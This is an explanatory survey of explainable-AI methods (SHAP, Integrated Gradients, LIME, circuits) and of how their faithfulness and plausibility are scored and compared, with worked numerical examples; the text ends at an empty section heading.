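# Comparing explainability and transparency methods for AI systems: evaluation and reporting

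## Kinds of explanation and how they are scored

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that studies how to show why an AI system behaves as it does. This is difficult because developers choose a neural network's design, data and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numerical weights that turn an input into an output. Developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. A model may give correct answers for reasons its developers would reject, and the answers alone may not reveal this. Researchers have responded by developing many methods for producing explanations, along with a second literature on how to score them.

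Authors use the basic terms inconsistently. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of evaluation metrics, lists transparency, interpretability and explainability among the terms whose varying meanings make comparison harder. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats interpretability and explainability as synonyms.

Transparency here means what a developer lets others see. Interpretability is a property of a model, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as how far a person can predict, audit or modify the model's behaviour from its structure alone. An explanation is an account of a particular behaviour. A lender that publishes every weight of a large neural network is transparent, though nobody could tell from those weights why the network turned down one applicant. A competitor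 that uses a secret five-question decision tree has an interpretable model but no transparency. Either lender could explain a rejection by listing the facts that counted most against the applicant.

The umbrella term transparency evidence covers any explanation, measurement or disclosure that someone offers to show how an AI system works or behaves.

### Four kinds of evidence

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it, so a doctor can compare these reasons with medical knowledge. A rationale is coarser because it only identifies which part of the input mattered, such as the two sentences that led a classifier to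 label a film review negative. Researchers can turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping only the highest-scoring features.

Shapley values, one common basis for attributions, come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to a model, one adds the input features one at a time, records how much the output changes as each arrives, and averages each feature's change over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this idea. With n features, and v(S) for the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known, feature i receives

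φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a reference input to stand for the features being absent, for instance an all-black image. The method follows a straight line from the reference input x′ to the real input x and adds up how strongly the output F responds to each feature along the way:

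IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

These attributions sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at x′.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of one input by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution, and they can be misleading if the model being explained is far from linear even near that input.

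Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can give different attributions for the same function and input because they define attribution differently. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and reference input (0, 0), which leaves an output of 1 to divide between the features. The Shapley calculation averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature added changes nothing, because the other is still 0, and the second raises the output to 1, so each feature gets ½. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), where x₁ is always the smaller number, so the output responds only to x₁, which gets the full 1. Both answers follow from their definitions, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective", though they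 also argued from axioms that Integrated Gradients has a special standing. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and derives the method from different sets of axioms, so choosing a method means choosing which axioms to accept.

Circuits and learned internal features describe what happens inside a network, whereas attributions cover only its input. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An internal feature is a pattern in those activations, often a direction, that tracks a concept and changes related behaviour when researchers strengthen or suppress it. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour.

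Barez and colleagues give the induction circuit as a simple example. After the sequence A B C A B, a language model should predict C. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, copies the identity of each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next position, so the position that holds C also records that B came before it. Another head, operating at the final B, finds that position and raises the probability of C. Researchers test such an account by ablation, which means replacing part of the network and seeing how the output changes.

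Written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, is the text that a language model produces before its answer. If a user asks whether a train that leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes arrives before 16:00, the model might write that 14:10 plus 95 minutes is 15:45, and then answer yes. This text requires no extra explanation method and anyone can read it, but the network's computation may not have gone through the same steps. Jacovi and Goldberg raised this concern about an older design, in which an additional component learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decisions. This training favours convincing text but does not guarantee that it is accurate.

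Developers also publish documents about their systems. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) describes model cards, which set out what a model does and for whom, and datasheets, which record a dataset's origin, collection and intended uses. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes an "explainability card" for users and regulators, with one part describing an explanation method and another reporting its scores. For an image classifier, such a card might name the heat-map method used to produce the explanations and give that method's results on a set of test images. The reader depends on the developer's choice of what to measure and report.

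### From a model to a conclusion

Researchers make several choices between training a model and reaching a conclusion such as "LIME explains this model better than attention does". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) provides an example. It is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the correct answer. In one dataset, a model must label film reviews as positive or negative. The paper compares LIME with two other sources of token scores: gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each token, and attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each token.

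| Link | In the film-review result | Another choice open to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model BERT followed by a recurrent network | A different network with similar accuracy |
| Output explained | Probability of the label the model predicts | The raw score before conversion to a probability |
| Explanation method | LIME | Gradients or attention weights |
| Explanation | An importance score for every token | A selection of whole sentences |
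| Metric | Comprehensiveness: the fall in probability after deletion of the top-ranked 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens | A single cut-off at the average length of a human rationale |
| Score | 0.187, an average | The share of reviews on which LIME beats its rivals |
| Conclusion | LIME's rankings are more comprehensive than those from attention (0.129) | "LIME is the more faithful method" |

Deleting the tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability for its own label by about 19 percentage points on average. Deleting tokens in random order lowered it by about 6 points, which provides a baseline for interpreting the larger drop. The last row matters as much as the others because the broader conclusion goes beyond one model, one dataset and one metric.

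The everyday word "explanation" covers two of these links, the procedure and its product. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the resulting account the explanans, and keep "explanation" for the process that leads from one to the other. For example, a heat map over a photograph is an explanans, and the algorithm that drew it is the explanation.

### Properties and metrics

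A property is a quality one wants in an explanation, and a metric is a procedure that measures it numerically. For example, comprehensiveness is a metric for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does.

Gipiškis and Kurasova stress that no property has a single, exact metric, and results on film reviews support this. DeYoung and colleagues scored faithfulness by comprehensiveness, the fall in probability when the top-ranked tokens are deleted, and by sufficiency, the fall when the model receives only those tokens. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. LIME leads on both metrics. Gradients score better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097). These gaps are small and have no error margins, so they are weak evidence of which of the two methods is better, but they show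 that a ranking can depend on whether researchers delete the important tokens or keep them.

Metrics also rest on assumptions. Gipiškis and Kurasova discuss the deletion test, which masks the highest-ranked features step by step and measures the area under the model's confidence curve. A smaller area is better because it means confidence fell steeply and early. The test relies on the assumption that masking a feature, for example with a black or blurred patch, is a fair substitute for removing it. If the masked image is unlike anything in the training data, confidence may drop for that reason alone, and a method could score well by picking the patches whose masking damages the image most. Conversely, a sound explanation scores badly when two features carry the same information, because the model can still rely on the unmasked one and its confidence stays high.

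In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished artefacts of altering the input from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Most of the field continued to use empirical metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with relevant metrics and sorted those metrics into 41 groups.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

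Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. ERASER approximates it by agreement with human annotators, so a method scores well if it ranks the tokens that people marked above the rest. On the film reviews, attention scores 0.417, gradients 0.385, and LIME 0.280, which is little better than the 0.259 for a random order. This reverses the comprehensiveness ranking, but LIME led on both measures for two other ERASER datasets, one on checking factual claims and one on logical inference between sentences.

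Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation shows the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it makes a decision with legal force seem better supported than it is.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In another of their invented cases, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The two authors conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation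 matched the model would already understand the model.

An explanation can look odd because the model is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, and LIME's explanations highlighted the snow. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. A scorer who rewarded highlights on the animal would have marked these explanations down.

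The researchers knew the explanation was correct to highlight the snow because they had built the flaw themselves. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that in ordinary use, a strange heat map may come from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method, and nobody can tell which by looking.

Plausibility and faithfulness may still increase together in some settings. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them in language models' explanations, using GPT-4o to judge plausibility. The paper urges caution because the sample was small.

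### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, most claims of interpretability rested on either usefulness in some application or a convenient numerical proxy. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that both approaches relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted evaluations into three levels.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains, and suits cases where human studies have already validated the proxy. Comprehensiveness and the deletion test are examples. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people simplified tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say how the input would have to change to change the output. Application-grounded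 evaluation has experts do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the system's help. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend that these studies also measure how much explanations written by people would help, as a baseline. Cost rises steeply from functionally-grounded to application-grounded evaluation.

Later authors kept the scheme, with changes. Dembinsky and colleagues merge the two levels that involve people. Gipiškis and Kurasova ask researchers to state the level of every new metric, and they report from eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 that researchers rely heavily on proxies. In their view, the common mistake is to draw conclusions about people from a purely technical metric. ERASER's figure of 0.187 concerns what a model's output depends on and doesn't show whether a reader of the explanation would catch an error. Expert studies are also limited. If doctors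 diagnosed better with a system's explanations, that would show that the explanations help, but it wouldn't show that they are faithful, because the case of the random highlights shows that unfaithful explanations can help too.

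## When two explainability results can be compared

Two explainability results are comparable when a difference between them can come only from the thing a researcher wants to compare. Someone who wants to know whether LIME or Integrated Gradients gives the better account of a model has to hold everything else fixed. In practice this means five conditions:

- Both results explain the same output of the model and divide the input into the same features.
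- Both concern the same question about that output.
- The explanation methods use the same settings, such as the reference input.
- The scores come from the same metric, run with the same code.
- The models and datasets are the same, or similar enough not to account for the difference.

Two explanations of a single prediction can be compared only if they cover the same output and features, address the same question and use the same settings. Scores that rank one method above another must also come from the same metric, code, model and data.

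### The same output and the same features

A classifier usually produces a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If a feature adds 2 to both raw scores in a two-class model, an attribution of one class's raw score credits the feature with 2, but an attribution of that class's probability credits it with 0. This is because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Both attributions are correct because they explain different outputs.

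Results can also be hard to compare when they use different features. An image method can attribute importance to single pixels or to superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels). Suppose 100 pixels that show a dog receive 0.01 each and one background pixel receives 0.05. The background pixel comes first in a ranking of pixels, but the dog's patch comes first in a ranking of patches, with a total of 1. Sarpong and Commey therefore hold that such results are not directly comparable unless a study states how it groups the features.

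Drawing style matters when people judge explanations. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey by Zofia Frackowiak, a master's student, on three methods that highlight parts of animal photographs. The methods' different graphical formats confused people in the pilot, so Frackowiak redrew all the highlights in one style. In the main survey, 148 people gave 1,045 points to ProtoPNet, 763 to ACE and 643 to RISE. These points measure only plausibility, and without the redrawing they might have reflected a colour scheme.

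### The same question and the same settings

Suppose a model computes f = 3a + 2b, so the inputs a = 1 and b = 2 give an output of 7. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a single reference input both multiply each feature's coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value.

| Reference input (a, b) | Output at the reference | Attribution to a | Attribution to b | Sum |
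|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 | 2 × (2 − 0) = 4 | 7 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 | 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 | 1 |

With the reference (0, 0), b contributes most and both features raise the output. With the reference (0, 3), a contributes most and b lowers the output. The model and input are the same in both cases, but the first attribution explains why the output is 7 rather than 0, and the second explains why it is 7 rather than 6. If f is a credit score and b is the number of years an applicant has held a bank account, two years raise the score compared with none and lower it compared with three.

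The effect also occurs in real models. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which Integrated Gradients gave most features a different sign depending on whether the reference was all zeros or an average input. They regard this disagreement as a fault only when researchers leave the reference unstated or present one attribution as the only correct one.

A plain gradient measures something different again, which is how fast the output changes as each feature increases. For this model it is (3, 2), so feature a ranks first. Gradient × input, a common method that multiplies the gradient by the input values, gives (3, 4), so feature b ranks first.

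Shapley values have a less visible setting, the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be unknown. An interventional value function fills in the unknown feature from a reference distribution, regardless of the known features. A conditional one fills it in with values that are likely given the known features. Suppose a model computes f = a, b is always an exact copy of a, and both average 0 but equal 1 in this input. Under the interventional value function, a receives 1 and b receives 0, because the model never uses b. Under the conditional one, knowing b is enough to determine that a is 1, so each receives ½. An auditor looking for a forbidden feature would therefore reach opposite conclusions about b under the two value functions. Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value reported without its value function "underdetermined".

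### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought that importance values from different methods were not directly comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

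The researchers based six measures of agreement on these habits. The last column below shows the results for the linear model's two attributions, (3, 4) and (3, −2), with both features in the top k.

| Measure | What it calculates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations include | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank | 0 |
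| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | ½ |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the rankings of chosen features | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0 |

A single pair of explanations can therefore show full agreement or complete disagreement, depending on the measure.

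Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input). They used criminal risk scores from the COMPAS system, German credit records, news sentences and photographs. For methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of what they found.

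Methods often disagreed. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple inputs. On news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Results varied most on photographs, where the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP over superpixels but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the image units may matter, but their comparison can't establish this because the methods changed along with the units.

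In the COMPAS results, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while gradient × input and Integrated Gradients multiply slopes by a distance, which can reverse the order of a and b even in the linear model f = 3a + 2b. At least part of the disagreement therefore arises because the two pairs measure different things.

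Practitioners had no settled way to handle disagreements between explanations. In a second study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7.0% of those that involved that method. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned a match with intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed a further metric such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

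### Checks before calling a disagreement real

Sarpong and Commey, in their July 2026 survey, propose four steps for investigating a disagreement between two methods:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and reference inputs.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget, for example more samples or integration steps.
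4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no mismatch.

The attributions (3, 4) and (3, −2) fail at step 2. The min(x₁, x₂) example, where Shapley values split the credit equally and Integrated Gradients assign it all to x₁, passes every step because the output, features and reference input are the same and both calculations are exact. Sarpong and Commey also state a stricter principle, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, reference input, path and perturbation distribution. Under this principle, the min disagreement is due to the choice of method, because Integrated Gradients follow a straight path and Shapley values do not.

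That seems too strict, because a known difference in definition can also be informative. With the same single reference input, the two methods agree on every model that is a sum of separate functions of its features. If their exact calculations differ, the model's features must therefore interact, as x₁ and x₂ do in min(x₁, x₂). The four steps are still useful for ruling out accidental mismatches.

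### The same metric and the same code

A shared metric name is no guarantee of a shared measurement. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, examined 17 software toolkits for scoring explanations and ran one metric, infidelity, in several of them. Infidelity measures how well an attribution predicts the effect of changing the input:

INFD = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ].

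Here I is a random change to the input x, and φ is the attribution. I·φ is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution, which gives the predicted change in output. The rest of the inner bracket is the actual change. A lower score is better.

Le and colleagues produced three explanations for one classifier and one image of a handwritten digit. They scored each explanation with the metric's original code and with three toolkits at their default settings. GradientShap approximates Shapley values from gradients, and saliency uses the gradient at each pixel. The last column is calculated from their figures.

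| Code | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency ÷ Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the different ways the toolkits change the input by default. A paper using Quantus could report that saliency is hundreds of times worse than Integrated Gradients, while one using Captum could report that they are close. The order of the three methods was the same each time, so Le and colleagues still see value in comparisons within a toolkit. However, one image and three methods are weak evidence that the order would usually stay the same in a different toolkit.

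Infidelity also favours explanations that predict how the output changes when an input changes. In the linear model, lowering b by 1 lowers the output by 2. The gradient (3, 2) predicts this exactly. The attribution (3, 4) predicts a fall of 4, so it has a squared error of 4, although it is the correct Integrated Gradients result for its reference input. Using the same code to score both explanations does not make the comparison fair if the metric suits only one of them.

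Two studies are less likely to use the same metric because so many exist. Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 in the 362 publications they reviewed, then merged them into 41 groups. A few groups are very large. In one, 119 publications proposed a way of checking explanations against data with known answers, and in another, 75 proposed a test that alters the input, guided by the explanation. The median group includes only five publications, and eight groups include just one. Eighteen groups directly target fidelity, the review's term for faithfulness, but only two target consistency across repeated runs. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so readers often cannot tell whether an isolated score is high.

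Gipiškis and Kurasova, whose review of eleven surveys appeared in May 2026, found that papers use one metric name for different definitions and different names for one property. They list five recurring problems:

- Researchers introduce metrics without declaring which property they measure.
- Researchers report results without the context in which they are valid.
- Few proposals test how sensitive or stable the new metric is.
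- Researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
- Some metrics have no available code.

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues is one of the eleven surveys, so the two reviews are not independent confirmation of each other. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a standard reporting card as a remedy.

Selective choice of metrics also makes results hard to compare. Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would have produced a different decision, such as a slightly higher income that would have led to a loan approval. Stefanowski observes that many methods for generating them directly optimise particular criteria, and that papers introducing new methods generally show better results on selected metrics. Some of these criteria conflict. For example, the smallest change that reverses a decision may describe an applicant unlike any in the data,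 while a realistic applicant may require a larger change. Two papers that use different metrics can therefore both correctly report that their own method performs best.

### Comparable models and data

Krishna and colleagues found stronger disagreement on the German credit data than on COMPAS and suggested that the number of features might be responsible. Chance alone would produce some of this gap. Two methods that ranked features at random would have an average rank agreement of 1 in 7 on COMPAS, which has seven features, and 1 in 20 on the credit data, which has twenty. Feature agreement needs even more care because its chance level can be high. Two random rankings would share an average of 71% of their top five features on COMPAS, and never less than 60%, compared with an average of 25% on the credit data. A feature agreement of 0.7 would therefore be about chance level on COMPAS but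 well above it on the credit data. Studies that report agreement on different datasets should give the chance level next to the score.

Two models with the same accuracy can still produce different explainability results. On COMPAS, logistic regression and the neural network both reached an accuracy of 0.84, but explanation methods disagreed to a similar or greater degree on the neural network. If one study tests LIME on one of these models and another tests Integrated Gradients on the other, readers cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

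### Whether a better method could end the disagreement

If disagreement came only from flawed methods, researchers could hope to replace them with one good method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a limit on what a large class of methods can offer. Their argument has four premises:

- The method is complete, which means that its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at the reference (or the average output, if the reference is a distribution).
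- The method is linear, so the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the attributions for each function.
- The set of possible models is moderately rich. It includes functions with enough bends that their behaviour near the input does not follow from their values elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The user wants to infer how the model behaves when the input changes, and relies on the attribution to do so.

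Under these premises, the user can do no better than random guessing in the worst case. The result applies to Integrated Gradients and SHAP because both are complete and linear.

An example with one feature shows the mechanism. Let the reference input be 0 and the real input be 1. One model is f(x) = x. Another, g, equals 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But a small increase in x from the real input raises f and lowers g. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell the models apart, so if they guess "raises" with probability p, they are right for f with probability p and for g with probability 1 − p. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would without the attribution. By linearity, the argument extends to many features, because one can build a larger model by adding functions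 of single features.

The theorem is about what a user can infer from an attribution, not whether methods agree. In the example, every complete method gives an attribution of 1, but the user still cannot tell which way the output will move. Surveys sometimes describe the theorem more broadly. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no attribution method can combine linearity, completeness and a faithfulness-style criterion, and conclude that disagreement is unavoidable.

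*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods disagree less, with an adjustable setting for the amount of disagreement. This could spare practitioners conflicting explanations, but the methods would agree because the model had changed, which would not show that their explanations were accurate.

Bilodeau and colleagues' result depends on all of its premises, so it leaves open methods that don't satisfy every one. Gradients, for example, are not complete, and they distinguish the two models, with a slope of 1 for f and −1 for g. But they can support conclusions only about changes small enough for the slope to hold. They are also uninformative for some models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives piecewise constant functions as an example. A decision tree is such a function, and its gradient is zero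 almost everywhere, whichever features the tree uses.

Simple models are also an exception. In f = 3a + 2b, dividing each attribution by the feature's difference from its reference value recovers the coefficients 3 and 2 from both (3, 4) and (3, −2). Anyone who knows that the model is linear and knows the reference inputs can therefore extract the same facts from both sets of attributions, even though they look contradictory.

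Another possibility is to attribute to groups of features instead of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result, in which single-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for group attributions. Its impossibility result rests on different assumptions from the one Bilodeau and colleagues proved, so grouping features does not remove the limit they found.

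The paper recommends defining the task concretely and then querying the model directly. To learn whether raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output, one can run the model at both values and compare the results. In the example, f gives 1.1 and g gives 0.9 at x = 1.1, which answers the question without any attribution. The number of runs grows with the number of features and the range of changes under study, so this approach suits narrow questions, such as whether a higher income would have reversed a loan decision.

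## Faithfulness: what an explanation claims about the model

Two faithfulness metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders even when researchers use one model and one dataset and make no errors. This can happen because the usual definition of faithfulness leaves a lot open. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They then ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them. They found no agreed answer in the literature, only three assumptions that researchers use in its place:

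- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and counterexamples are easy to find. A program that adds two numbers and one that looks up their sum in a table give the same answers by different processes. The independence assumption fails whenever features interact, as in min(x₁, x₂).

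The two authors also oppose classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find an input where it misrepresents the model. They would rather assess how faithful a method is for a particular task or range of inputs.

Most faithfulness metrics give a graded score, but they test a model's behaviour instead of its reasoning. They treat an explanation as a claim about how the output would change if the input changed, and check whether the claim is true.

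### Three metrics

Let x be the input and s(x) the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the class it predicted for x. When the input changes, s is still the score for that same class. Let φ be an attribution and R a rationale.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced infidelity, the metric for attributions whose values differed so widely between toolkits:

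INFD(φ) = E[ (φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ].

This is the average squared difference between the fall in score that the attribution predicts for a random change I to the input and the actual fall, so lower is better.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to rationales:

SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(R),

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x∖R).

Here s(R) is the score when the model receives only the features in R, and s(x∖R) is the score when it receives everything else. A good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

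All three metrics require removing or changing features, which can create unnatural inputs. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of attribution methods can depend heavily on what replaces the removed features.

### How the rankings reverse

Suppose a model scores how positive a film review is. It gives 0.6 if the review contains "superb" (a) or "wonderful" (b), and adds 0.3 if it contains "funny" (c). A review with all three words scores 0.9.

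| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {c} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness ranks {c} ("funny") first, while sufficiency ranks {a} ("superb") first. Deleting "superb" does not change the score because "wonderful" is still there, but "superb" alone supports a higher score than "funny" alone. Both results are exact, so more data or better code would not make the rankings agree. "Funny" is the better answer if the reader wants to know which word the score depends on, and "superb" is better if the reader wants the word that best supports the prediction by itself.

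Infidelity can rank two attributions in the opposite order if the input is changed in a different way. One attribution for this review is (0, 0, 0.3), the fall in score when each word is deleted alone. Another is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), the Shapley values with an empty review as the reference.

| Words deleted at a time | Infidelity of (0, 0, 0.3) | Infidelity of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.06 |
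| Two | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the choice of input changes can determine which explanation method has the lowest infidelity. The gradient is best when the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time. Removing features individually is best when each change sets one feature to zero. Shapley values are best when the changes set groups of features to zero, with a particular weight for each group size.

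No attribution can score a perfect zero in both rows of the table, because single deletions require a and b to receive 0 each and double deletions require them to sum to 0.6. A poor score can therefore mean that the model does not suit this form of explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an explanation's score next to a measure of how well the best possible additive explanation could fit the model.

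Reversals can occur even with an ordinary model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the score. They compare three attributions for one input, and each of the three metrics ranks a different one first.

With trained models, the reversal that DeYoung and colleagues found on film reviews recurs in most of their other datasets. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention beat gradients on sufficiency in five. The sufficiency gaps in those five were only 0.009 to 0.015, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any one result.

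### The faithfulness specification

Shanklin and colleagues propose a common form for such metrics:

Faith(e) = A[ ℓ(e, s(x), s(x′)) ], with x′ drawn from ν.

The explanation e is an attribution or a rationale. The other symbols stand for three choices, which together make up a faithfulness specification:

- **Comparisons (ν).** These are the altered inputs x′ on which to run the model, and how often to use each.
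- **Assessment rule (ℓ).** This gives a value to the model's response in each comparison, with higher values for responses that favour the explanation.
- **Aggregation (A).** This combines the values into one score, usually by averaging.

Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the rationale is removed from the input. Sufficiency keeps only the rationale, which does better if the score stays high. Each metric uses a single comparison, so there are no results to aggregate.

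When a metric makes several comparisons, its result depends on how it combines them. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of features and correlates the falls in the score with the summed attributions of the removed features. If each group is a single word, doubling the attribution (0, 0, 0.3) to (0, 0, 0.6) leaves this correlation at 1. The infidelity for the same deletions rises from 0 to 0.03, because infidelity penalises errors in size as well as in pattern.

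Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in this form and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Metric | Comparison | Result that favours the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Input after a random change | The attribution predicts the change in score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Input with a random group of features replaced | Summed attributions rise and fall with the change in score |
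| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | The score falls |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Input with more and more top-ranked features replaced | The score falls early |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Input with noise added to top-ranked features | The score changes a lot in either direction |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high |
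| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Blurred image with top-ranked pixels restored | The score recovers early |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Input with noise added to all other features | The score barely changes |

Each rewritten metric ranks every pair of explanations in the same order as the original. A metric can sometimes be split into components in more than one way, because some calculations could belong to either the assessment rule or the aggregation.

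### Is faithfulness incomplete, contested or just hard to measure?

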